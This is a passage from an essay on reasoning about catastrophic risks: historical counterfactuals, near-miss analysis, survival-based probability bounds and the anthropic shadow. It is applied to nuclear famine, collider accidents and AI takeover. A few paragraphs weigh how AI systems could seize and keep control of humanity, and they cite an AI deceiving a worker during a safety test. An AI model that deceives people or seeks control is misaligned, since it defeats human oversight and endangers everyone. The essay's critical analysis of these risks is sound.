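2. Such a narrative makes a future outcome believable by showing that its subject is already on the way there. Marxists, for example, told the history of class struggle as a route to communism.
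3. In an unprecedented change, the subject itself disappears, or something else takes its place.
4. So no single story connects the past with that future, and the past can't make it believable in this way.

A history of France can include several revolutions because it is about France throughout, but a history that begins with humans and ends with machines that have replaced them changes its subject partway through.

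In *Historical Futures and the Pull of the Past* (2025), Simon uses the term "anticipation paradox" for a further difficulty, which is that historical understanding limits what people can imagine about the future, even when they are being very imaginative. People trying to anticipate something entirely new have to describe it in terms that come from the past. For example, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Simon discusses in the 2018 paper, predicted in 1993 that machines more intelligent than people would sweep away all the previous rules. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two later, he had only analogies to offer, and he chose the rise of humankind. Ord's argument for claim A uses much the same analogy.

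People still act on these prospects. According to Simon, they used to act to bring about a future they wanted, and now they act to avoid the worst. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. In 2015 its board called for stronger international institutions to control dangerous technologies, but it had no particular future in mind for those institutions to achieve.

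In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) even suggests that historians can get in the way of such action. The Anthropocene is a proposed epoch in which human activity has transformed the Earth. Simon argues that the further back scholars trace the epoch's origins, the more it looks like business as usual and the less urgent it seems. He allows that somebody might develop another kind of historical thinking that could recognise the unprecedented.

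He is right that it is a mistake to treat nuclear war as the next stage in the history of bombing. A general who does so may expect the survivors to clear the rubble and reopen the factories, as people did after 1945, but if N is true, most of the survivors would be starving.

But people can connect an event with the past without telling a story that leads up to it. Torricelli didn't need a history of mercury to predict how high a column of it would stand. Similarly, the evidence for N is mostly about causes, which can produce something new when they occur on a new scale. Simon's argument is compatible with this. He writes that it does not matter to his account of historical thinking whether any of these catastrophes will take place. So his account offers no way to judge the evidence for them.

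The point about the central subject also applies much better to A than to N. The people who starve in N are the same people who lived before the war, and a story can end with the death of its subject, as most biographies do. Extinction can also be gradual. Jørgensen's *Extinction and the End of Futures* describes it as a prolonged and possibly reversible transition. Passenger pigeons had almost vanished from the wild by 1900, but the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Humanity could take generations to die out after a nuclear war, and historians could write about much of the decline.

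### From alternative pasts to alternative futures

Historians also study things that did not happen. The historian David Staley argued in *A History of the Future* (2002) that writing scenarios closely resembles historical thinking, and that the methods for tracking alternative pasts also work for alternative futures. Suppose a historian asks what would have happened in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. She changes that one event, leaves the rest of Europe as it was, and uses what she knows about governments and alliances to work out the consequences. A futures researcher does much the same when asking what would follow if somebody shot a president next year.

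This is a good reply to the complaint about precedents. Nobody has ever observed an alternative past, so if reasoning about unobserved events were impossible, historians couldn't say that anything in the past made a difference. The futures researcher has a harder job, though, because she also has to guess at the starting conditions, while the historian can look up which alliances existed in 1914.

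Historians need a way to exclude silly alternatives to what happened. Niall Ferguson, in his introduction to *Virtual History* (1997), proposed admitting only alternatives that people at the time considered, as shown by documents from the period. He reasoned that people in the past did not know which future would come about and made decisions with several in mind.

Virmajoki argues that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient for an alternative to be possible. Claim N shows why it isn't necessary. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments considered nuclear war, but not the possibility that smoke from burning cities would darken the sky over much of the world. Scientists drew attention to that danger only in 1982. A historian who followed Ferguson would have to leave the cold and the famine out of any account of what a war in 1962 might have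 done, although the smoke would have behaved the same way even if nobody had thought about it. The test isn't sufficient either, because people often consider things that can't happen. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but he could never have turned lead into gold in a furnace.

Ferguson's test works better for decisions than for their consequences. A minister can't choose an option that nobody has thought of, so a historian who says the minister might have chosen differently should show that somebody had thought of the alternative.

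### What a framework commits people to

Virmajoki's *Frameworks in Historiography. Explanation, Scenarios, and Futures* gives a fuller account of how explaining the past bears on the future. Its main example is again Eddington's eclipse expedition of 1919. Historians have proposed three factors that may explain why Eddington announced that starlight bends by the amount Einstein had predicted: he wanted to reconcile scientists after the war, Einstein's theory was interesting and testable, and Eddington was selective about which photographs to use, since some didn't agree with the theory.

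On Woodward's view of explanation, if Eddington's efforts explain why somebody observed the bending of light in 1919, then nobody would have observed it that year without him. Fairly ordinary knowledge is enough to support that counterfactual. The war had damaged relations between British and German scientists, and it seems no one else was both willing and able to carry out such an expedition.

It is harder to say why anybody observed the bending at all, and whether someone else would have done it later if Eddington had never lived. A historian can't answer this without some view of how science works in general. Virmajoki calls such a view a framework, a set of factors and principles that supposedly govern a domain. One example is falsificationism, Popper's view that scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them. On this view, somebody else would have tried to refute Einstein's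 theory, so Eddington was dispensable. Another historian may think that social and cultural structures determine what scientists accept, and that theories and tests matter little. She would study the scientific community of the 1920s and might reach a different answer.

The photographs complicate the falsificationist's answer. Some scholars have claimed that the data could justify different results depending on which photographs one uses. If that is right, somebody would still have tested the theory without Eddington, but a more impartial astronomer could not have established the bending from the same photographs. The framework is unchanged, but it now implies that Eddington made a difference after all. This is why Virmajoki calls a framework only the backbone of a counterfactual scenario, since the historian must also know the circumstances. (The choice of photographs may have been sounder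 than this suggests. In 1979, astronomers measured the rejected plates again with better equipment, and the result was closer to Einstein's figure than to the main rival, which was half as large.)

Finally, a framework for explaining the past also applies to the future. If somebody else would have tested Einstein's theory because scientists try to refute bold theories, then we should expect scientists to try to refute the next bold theory too. A historian who explains the 1919 test this way is committed to a set of possible futures in which scientists try to refute bold theories. Virmajoki calls this the "put-your-money-where-your-mouth-is" principle. There is more than one possible future because the framework's principles have different consequences in different circumstances.

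The principle connects claim A with history, even though nothing like A has happened. Anyone who accepts Ord's explanation of humanity's power over other animals should accept that humans might lose that power to something more intelligent and better at cooperating. People can avoid this conclusion by choosing a different explanation, for example that humanity's power comes mostly from tools and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. But then they have to ask what would happen if machines also acquired that knowledge, much of which is written down.

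This makes A a possible future, but it doesn't make it likely. Even counting A as possible depends on the framework still applying. Virmajoki says that our scenarios have to make sense to us, and he admits that the future might not make sense to us. Simon could reasonably answer that the most important changes may be the ones we can't make sense of, because no principle drawn from human history need hold for something that replaces humanity. This reply is much weaker against N, because smoke and hunger would work as they always have.

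### When frameworks disagree

It is hard to show that a framework is wrong. Virmajoki draws here on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who divided the history of science into an internal part, which fits the framework, and an external part, which explains the exceptions. Suppose a theory fails a test and scientists go on believing it. This seems to count against falsificationism, but a falsificationist can reply that the scientists had heard a rumour that the test was a fraud, and sometimes such a reply is true. Counterfactuals can't settle whether the framework is wrong either, because historians use the framework to construct them.

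Virmajoki accepts that no single case can refute a framework, but he thinks constant failure counts against one. He says that frameworks are a central source of disagreement among historians and that philosophers still have to work out how to assess them. This is a large gap because the choice of framework can determine which futures a person takes seriously.

No nuclear war broke out between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some people explain this by deterrence, saying that leaders on both sides were careful because they knew the other would retaliate. Others explain it largely by luck, since leaders blundered into several crises that could easily have gone wrong. If deterrence prevented war, the main worry is a leader who doesn't fear retaliation or who thinks an attack has already begun. If it was largely luck, another crisis like the one in 1962 may well end in war. Each new crisis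 that passes without a war fits both explanations, because either caution or luck could have prevented it.

Someone judging a risk claim can still find out how much of it depends on the disputed framework. The disagreement over deterrence greatly affects estimates of the chance of war, but hardly affects estimates of what smoke would do to harvests. If both frameworks lead to the same conclusion, there is no need to choose between them. Where they diverge, whoever makes the claim should say which framework they are using and what record of failure would make them abandon it. It also helps if people have tested the framework's principles on other subjects, as they have tested principles about how crops respond to cold.

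The economist George DeMartino goes further than Virmajoki. In *The Tragic Science* (2022), a book about the harm that economists cause, he argues that causal claims in economics depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and he doubts that economists have any reliable way to find the correct counterfactual. To say how many jobs a trade agreement destroyed, for instance, they must estimate how many factories would have closed without it, and economists with different models will give different estimates.

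Some answers are still better than others. Doctors can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, but they can learn the drug's average effect by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a large group and comparing the two halves. Nobody can run such a trial on nuclear wars or AI takeovers, so DeMartino's doubts apply more strongly there. They are a good reason to distrust any exact figure for how many people would have died if a nuclear war had begun in 1962.

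Someone assessing a risk often doesn't need to know exactly what would have happened if events had gone differently. It may be enough to know that a terrible outcome could easily have followed.

### Making near misses worse

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, developed a method of looking for such outcomes and described it in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019). Psychologists call a thought about how things could have gone better an upward counterfactual, and a thought about how they could have gone worse a downward one. People readily think "if only" after a disaster, but after a lucky escape they are more likely to feel relieved and forget about it, so they don't learn what it could have taught them.

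The analyst starts with an event that did limited harm, changes a circumstance that could easily have been different, and works out what would have followed. She then makes further changes until they become far-fetched.

The hijacking of Air France flight 8969 suits this method well. On 24 December 1994, four armed men seized the plane in Algiers. They killed three passengers and had the crew fly to Marseille, where they demanded far more fuel than the plane needed to reach Paris. The French authorities had information that the men meant to blow up the plane over the city or crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Commandos stormed the plane and killed the hijackers, and the remaining passengers survived.

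If the authorities had instead supplied the fuel and let the plane leave, it might have reached Paris, but none of the hijackers could fly it, and the pilots would probably have refused to hit a building. So the analyst must also suppose that some of the hijackers had taken flying lessons. The result is a terrorist attack that uses an airliner full of fuel as a missile against a famous building. On 11 September 2001, hijackers who had trained as pilots carried out attacks of this kind in New York and Washington.

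This looks more impressive in hindsight than it would have in 1995. An analyst then would have produced many other scenarios from the same hijacking, most of which never happened, and she could not have used the method to work out which one to fear. But she could have found this one without any precedent for it, and it pointed to practical precautions, such as stronger cockpit doors.

The same procedure works for a nuclear false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from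 clouds as missile launches.

Here are some changes that would have made things worse:

| Change | Is there support for it? |
|---|---|
| Another officer is on duty and reports a real attack. | Yes. Petrov used his own judgement, and others might have judged differently. |
| The system shows hundreds of missiles instead of five. | Yes. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. |
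| Soviet leaders don't wait for ground radar to confirm the attack. | Some. They had only minutes to decide and were afraid of a surprise attack. |
| They order a nuclear strike. | Very little. No leader has ever ordered one in response to a warning. |

The second change is especially useful because it removes Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm and is based on a real event. But the American case is also somewhat reassuring, because officers compared the warning with satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and stood down within minutes. An analyst has to count the checks that worked as well as the errors.

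The false alarm of 1983 supports the claim that a nuclear war could start by mistake. People often say that the world came very close to one, but to support that, somebody would also have to estimate how Soviet leaders would have responded to a report of an attack. DeMartino doubts that anyone can get this kind of counterfactual right.

The method is also one-sided by design. Anyone can turn a harmless event into a catastrophe by adding enough bad luck. For example, a driver who sneezed could have swerved into a lorry carrying explosives past a chemical plant. The analyst should therefore report how many changes she made and how well supported each one is.

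In *Counterfactual Construction of the Future* (2015), the Bulgarian futures researcher Mariana Todorova proposed applying this kind of reasoning, the historian's "what if", to future events. She calls the method counterfactual forecasting. Roughly, the forecaster looks for points where events could turn, varies what happens there, and works out what could follow. For the next false alarm, the forecaster might vary what the screens show, what the duty officer reports, and how long the leaders wait.

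This exercise is useful because each turning point is also a place where somebody could intervene, but "forecasting" is too strong a word for it. Before imagining a different course of events, a historian can check that her account of the causes fits what happened. A forecaster has no outcome to check against and no probabilities for the branches, so the exercise gives her a set of scenarios, or a set of conditionals if she has good causal knowledge.

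### Building the whole from its parts

Parts of an unprecedented event may have precedents. Before 1969, nobody had walked on the Moon, but engineers had launched people into space, landed probes on the Moon, and flown a crew around it. They had good reason to think that a crewed landing was possible, although they still had to make the parts work together.

Claim N can be put together in a similar way.

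| Link | A precedent | How N would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Many cities burn. | American bombers burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities in 1945. | The cities would burn within days instead of months. |
| Smoke rises into the upper atmosphere. | Smoke from the Australian forest fires of 2019–20 did so. | There would be far more of it, and cities burn differently from forests. |
| Cold ruins harvests. | After the eruption of Tambora in 1815, summer frosts and failed harvests followed in New England and western Europe. | The cold would be more severe and last longer, and soot would cause it instead of volcanic gases. |
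| Countries keep their food. | In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other countries restricted exports of rice as prices rose. | The shortage would be much worse, and many governments might have collapsed. |

None of this needs a story in which history has been heading towards a nuclear famine. It needs only causes that have operated before and reasons to think they would operate together. The right-hand column shows where the argument could fail. Ten times as much smoke need not produce ten times as much cooling, and a country that restricts exports for a few months may behave differently when its neighbours are starving. (How well the precedents for smoke hold up is a matter for physicists, who can test it.)

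The links can also affect one another in ways that no single precedent shows. Japan was desperately short of food after the Second World War, and American shipments helped prevent a much worse famine. In most local disasters, someone outside can help. A large nuclear war would ruin harvests in the countries that now export the most grain, which would remove one of the main reasons past shortages didn't kill more people. On the other hand, people ate less meat in past wars and could do so again.

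A catastrophe can be unlikely even if every step leading to it has a precedent. If there were four steps, and each had a 50% chance of happening given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 1 in 16. Precedents show that steps like these can happen, but someone still has to estimate how likely each one is given the steps before it.

Claim C can't be put together in this way. Colliders and collisions have plenty of precedents, but nobody has ever seen a piece of strange matter absorb the ordinary matter around it. The claim depends on that step, and precedents for the other steps don't make up for its lack of one.

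Claim A falls in between. AI systems have pursued aims that their developers did not intend, as the boat-racing program did, and they have also deceived people. OpenAI reported in 2023 that during a safety test, GPT-4 told a hired worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. Small human forces have also taken over much larger societies. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than two hundred men, although the Spaniards needed decades and many local allies to complete the conquest. An AI system would not need an army at the start if it could persuade people to fight for it.

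The forecast that developers will build systems more capable than any human group rests largely on a trend, so it has the weaknesses Popper pointed out. But the last link, in which the systems keep control of all humanity permanently, most clearly lacks a precedent. No ruler has ever controlled everyone, and every past empire has fallen or lost much of its power. Human control over other species is the nearest comparison, but gorillas did not build us and can't study our weaknesses.

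A defender of A can try to use a framework to connect it to history. Historians explain the fall of empires by causes such as succession disputes, defecting soldiers, and attacks by foreign rivals. A machine need not grow old, it might not depend on human soldiers, and if it controlled the whole world it would have no foreign rivals. By Virmajoki's principle, anyone who accepts those explanations should accept that a regime without these weaknesses could last much longer than any empire has.

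This is a serious argument, but it depends on a complete list of the reasons regimes fall. Empires also fail because their rulers misjudge societies too complicated for them to understand. Greater intelligence might reduce such mistakes, but the world the machine had to manage would also contain other machines, or copies of itself, and nobody knows from experience how they would get along.

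## What humanity's survival so far can show

Humanity has survived every danger it has met so far, and many people find that reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on how long a danger has existed and how likely people would have been to survive this long if it were serious. Nuclear weapons are a useful first case because their record is neither very short nor very long. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, 81 years ago.

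### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Dividing zero attacks by 81 years gives an annual risk of zero, which can't be right. A new driver who has gone a week without an accident shouldn't conclude that she will never have one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better method in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If an event has occurred in *s* out of *n* trials, the rule puts the probability that it will occur in the next trial at

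$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If each year is a trial, then *s* is 0 and *n* is 81, so the chance of a nuclear attack in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

Laplace derived the rule for someone who begins with no idea how probable the event is, which he took to mean that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally credible. Other priors arguably express ignorance too. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed one that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and it halves the answer to 0.6 per cent. The starting date matters too. If we include 1945, when American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1 year out of 82 had an attack, and Laplace's rule gives 2.4 per cent.

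The unit of time makes little difference to the figure for next year, which is still about 1.2 per cent if each day is a trial. The unit matters more when there are fewer trials. Three periods of 27 years have passed without an attack, so the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of one in the next 27 years, compared with 25 per cent if we count single years. With no record at all, the result depends almost entirely on the unit. Applied in late August 1945, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of another attack within a year if we counted years, and 99.7 per cent if we counted days.

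More seriously, the rule gives the same 1.2 per cent probability to everything that hasn't happened in those 81 years. That includes a nuclear attack of any kind, a war that burns several hundred cities, and a war that kills everyone. These can't all be equally likely, since the last two would involve nuclear attacks. Laplace knew that his rule was only for people with no other information. He calculated the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow from five thousand years of sunrises, and added that they were far higher for anyone who understood why it rises.

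Another way to use the record is to ask how surprising it would be if the danger had a certain size. The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of *n* years without the event is

$$(1-h)^n$$

| Annual hazard of a nuclear attack | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
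|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 99% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual hazard of 5 per cent. But it would be only about twice as likely if the hazard were 0.1 per cent as if it were 1 per cent, and the difference between those two rates matters a great deal to anyone planning for the next century.

A person's estimate today should therefore still depend on what they believed at the start. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the three hazards in the table were equally likely and no others were possible. By Bayes' theorem, her estimate of the risk in a single year should since have fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. If she had instead been 90 per cent sure of the highest hazard and divided the rest equally between the other two, her estimate today should be about 1.2 per cent.

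The hazard of nuclear war has not been constant, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. The absence of nuclear war limits estimates of the *average* hazard over the period, so it is a poor guide to this year's hazard if relations between governments have recently become much worse or much better. Counting only the years without a war also leaves out near misses, such as the 1983 false alarm that Petrov dealt with.

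### Two hundred thousand years of natural dangers

The same reasoning is much more powerful with a longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to estimate the risk from nature. Our ancestors had to survive every natural danger, including any that nobody has discovered, so a survival record covers risks that a list of known dangers might omit.

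They assumed a constant rate of extinction, written μ, which fits the fossil record of many other groups of species fairly well. The chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is then

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

They assumed that humans have survived for 200,000 years, roughly the age of the oldest fossils that are clearly of anatomically modern humans. If the annual chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long, so they concluded that the true rate is almost certainly lower. With an annual chance of 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is one in ten, so they judged the rate likely to be lower than that too. If the record begins with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the rate is likely to be below 1 in 870,000.

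These figures measure how badly a given rate fits the evidence, which is not quite the same as how improbable the rate is. Someone with an extremely strong prior belief in a high rate could still keep it. But other evidence also suggests a low rate. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even the highest estimate the three researchers cite for mammals is about two extinctions per million species per year.

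Humanity's survival so far is hardest to reconcile with very large volcanic eruptions, which by one estimate happen every 17,000 years. That frequency would be a problem if each eruption were likely to kill everyone, but the largest of the last two million years, at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, seems not to have come close. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

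The bound holds only for dangers that have stayed the same or declined over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If we apply the same method to that record, the one-in-ten standard rules out only annual hazards of nuclear attack above about 2.8 per cent, compared with about 0.001 per cent for natural extinction. AI systems of the kind described in claim A do not exist yet, so there is no record of surviving them. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone, across all the environments people live in. Living across a wide area protected our ancestors from local eruptions, but it would help less against weapons that governments could use all over the world at once.

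Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, even the lower figure would put the risk for 1962 at 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses. But our species' 200,000 years of survival don't by themselves show that we are safe from nuclear war, because nuclear weapons have existed for fewer than 100 of those years.

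Some dangers are only partly natural. Modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack. The bound is still somewhat useful in these cases. Anyone who claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must also accept that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as they used to be.

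### The anthropic shadow

An obvious objection to all of this is that anyone who examines the record is bound to find that humanity survived, because otherwise nobody would be here to examine it. This bias in evidence that only survivors can examine is called an observer selection effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that it makes estimates of natural risks too low.

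Suppose 1,000 planets each have an intelligent species. Over a million years, each planet has a 50 per cent chance of one gigantic eruption, and a species that suffers one has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and the species survives on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 species, and 50 of them, or one in eleven, will find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

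In general, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and a species survives it with probability *Q*, the true chance exceeds the share that survivors see by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. If a type of event always kills everyone, no surviving species will find one in its past, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence in low estimates of their probability. They say people may underestimate the danger from asteroid impacts, giant eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, especially where the estimates rely on traces found on Earth. Astronomers can reduce the bias by using evidence from beyond Earth, for instance by counting exploding stars in other galaxies or asteroids seen through telescopes.

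The objection also applies to claim C. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe partly because the Earth and the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Their concern was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so no one would be left to notice if cosmic rays had triggered it.

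Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure this bias. Humans had to develop the ability to date fossils before anyone could ask how long the species had lasted. If that ability arises by chance in a single step, allowing for the bias raises the 1 in 14,000 bound by a factor of only about 1.2, however improbable the step is. The effect is small because a species at very high risk of extinction would usually develop the ability early or never, so its scientists would find a shorter record than ours.

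Their answer fails if the ability needs a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then every species with scientists would find that it had survived at least that long. The researchers consider this implausible, since it would mean that chance has no effect on how fast a culture develops. They note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools about 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

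In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) goes further and denies that any correction is needed. He accepts the figure of 5.5 but thinks it is the wrong one for survivors, who know what is in their past and want to estimate how common eruptions are. The figure applies when we already know how common eruptions are and want to predict how many survivors will find one in their past.

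We can test his argument by adding 1,000 calmer planets, where the chance of an eruption is 10 per cent. On average, 900 of them have no eruption, and the species survives on 10 of the other 100. Suppose the inhabitants of some planet find no eruption in their past. That is true of 500 dangerous planets and 900 calm ones, so the chance that theirs is dangerous is 36 per cent. A distant astronomer who can also see the dead planets would get the same answer, because every dead planet had an eruption.

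If the inhabitants do find an eruption, there are 50 dangerous planets and 10 calm ones like theirs, so the chance that their planet is dangerous is 83 per cent. The distant astronomer would count 500 and 100, which also gives 83 per cent. Survivors see too few eruptions on average, but none of them should adjust their estimate because of this. Once they know how many eruptions there were, the fact that nobody died adds no information about how common eruptions are.

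The answer depends on whether being alive counts as evidence. On average, inhabitants survive on 910 of the calm planets but only 550 of the dangerous ones, so survival suggests a calm planet. Someone who thinks the inhabitants should ignore this, because they couldn't have found themselves dead, would treat both kinds of planet as equally likely for any survivor. That raises the first answer from 36 to 48 per cent.

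Thomas is more convincing here. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas compares the opposing view to a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones, because the net would have had those holes however many small fish there were. Survival is different, because it is less likely on a dangerous planet.

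Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on a disputed question about how people should reason if they don't know which person they are. On some views, learning that you are a particular person is evidence for worlds with fewer people, so chances that affect population size need special treatment. He would rather keep the ordinary rule that belief should match a known chance, and not let reasoning about coins depend on such a peculiar situation. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had also concluded that the simple estimate is probably sound, while allowing that its author might have missed something.

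*A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the bias but estimates that, in most plausible cases, correcting for it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future only by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. More worryingly, it suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, like a pin touching an overinflated balloon. This possibility applies only to dangers that build up over time, and the argument for it relies on the inference that Thomas rejects.

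### Evidence from other planets

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid the dispute for some dangers by using evidence that we could have seen whichever way things had gone. If cosmic rays had turned Mars into a black hole or strange matter, we would probably still be here, and astronomers could detect what was left by its gravitational pull on neighbouring planets. But every planet from Mercury to Neptune has lasted about 4.6 billion years, and many stars have lasted more than ten billion. This supports the cosmic-ray answer to claim C without relying on the Earth's survival.

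Vacuum decay needs a different argument because it would reach us at the same moment as the light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. In their model, the share of observers whose planet formed at time $t_p$ after the Big Bang is proportional to

$$f(t_p)\, e^{-t_p/\tau}$$

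where $f(t_p)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form and τ is the average time between catastrophes. The Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. This would be very surprising if τ were short, and they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that most catastrophes can't destroy a planet before it exists. An asteroid that passed through our part of space six billion years ago couldn't have harmed the Earth, which hadn't formed yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, late planets are as likely to survive a given time as early ones, and we can't infer the danger from the Earth's age. The objection is correct, but it hardly affects vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of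 space whether or not it contained a planet. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version and rely on the Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay.

If Thomas is right, the indirect approach was unnecessary. He calculates that our region's survival since the Big Bang excludes a τ below about 4.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 2.5 billion years at the same confidence level. Under either limit, the danger over a human lifetime is tiny, so people don't need to settle the philosophical question to stop worrying about natural vacuum decay.

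Tegmark and Bostrom note that their bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered microbes, which have no natural counterpart. But they extend it to colliders, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions far more often. They estimate that the risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion per year, though Kent disputes both the calculation and their description of such a risk as reassuringly small.

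### The failed prophets

A simpler argument from survival is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a modern version. Nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming were each supposed to destroy civilisation, and now AI is supposed to, but "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". *Memetic Judo #1*, a post opposing this argument, states it as an induction: no prediction of human extinction has ever come true, so such claims are generally dubious.

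The forum post *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies by appealing to the anthropic shadow. It argues that we are around to check the prophets only when they are wrong, so for all we know they may be very good at predicting the end of the world. This is a poor reply if Thomas is right, and one of the post's commenters saw why. Suppose you have a blue tile and flip a coin many times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that somebody paints the tile red. People whose tiles are still blue will have seen too few heads on average, but each of them should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads. Similarly, if one in ten prophecies of a certain kind came true, the chance that fifty independent ones would all fail is about 0.5 per cent, so people who live through fifty such failures have evidence that fewer than one in ten come true.

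They have learned that a prophet's confidence is very weak evidence. In 1844 thousands of Americans followed the preacher William Miller in expecting Christ to return on 22 October. The next morning was a good reason to distrust Miller's way of reading the Book of Daniel, and other people who used it. It had no bearing on what soot does to wheat. How far one failure counts against another claim depends on what the two have in common, such as a method, a theory or a habit of exaggeration. (Choosing which past cases to count is also a problem for expert forecasters.)

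Many of the supposed failures are also not failures. One prediction that did fail was the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 claim that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. That prediction was dated and unconditional, and it was wrong. Claim N, by contrast, is conditional on a large nuclear war. There hasn't been one, so N has not failed.

Defenders of present warnings can be just as careless with the record. In a list included in *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo considers only dangers that many relevant experts took seriously, and finds that most were real and that people averted them. The list has four entries, which he admits he compiled from memory. Counting a danger as averted also requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted, and that is often disputed.

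Any true prediction of extinction must come after a series of false ones, so even if every earlier prophecy was rightly called a failure, the record would look the same whether or not the latest one is true. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* compares this with Fermat's Last Theorem, where everyone who claimed a proof was wrong until Andrew Wiles. The earlier failures were a good reason to read his proof sceptically, but other mathematicians still had to read it to find out whether it was correct.

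## Estimating a probability from models and expert judgement

Reading a risk argument closely seldom settles whether it is right, so most people then ask how likely the catastrophe is. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each estimation method for its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its usefulness, and how easily a small research group could apply it. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria.

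| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events | A record of smaller events, or of the separate steps | The future may not resemble the record, and analysts can read the same record differently. |
| Adapting a scientific model | A working model of, say, the climate, and people who understand it | Its builders rarely designed it for extreme outcomes, so an extreme result may be a fault in the model. |
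| Fault tree | A list of the ways something can fail, with a probability for each | It omits failures nobody listed, and copes badly with causes that affect one another. |
| Individual judgement | One well-informed person | People are overconfident, and often don't show how they reached the number. |
| Survey of experts | Many people who judge independently | Members of a small field share biases and influence one another. |
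| Structured elicitation | A panel, a skilled organiser and several rounds of questions | It takes time, and members may feel pressure to agree. |

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system could fail. The analyst starts with the failure, such as an accidental nuclear war, writes down what could lead to it, and then does the same for each of those causes. Some causes must occur together (a false alarm *and* a leader who believes it), so she multiplies their probabilities. Others are alternatives (a faulty satellite *or* a misread exercise), so she adds their probabilities as an approximation. A Bayesian network is a more flexible diagram that also records how one part affects another, for example that a political crisis makes leaders more likely to believe an alarm.

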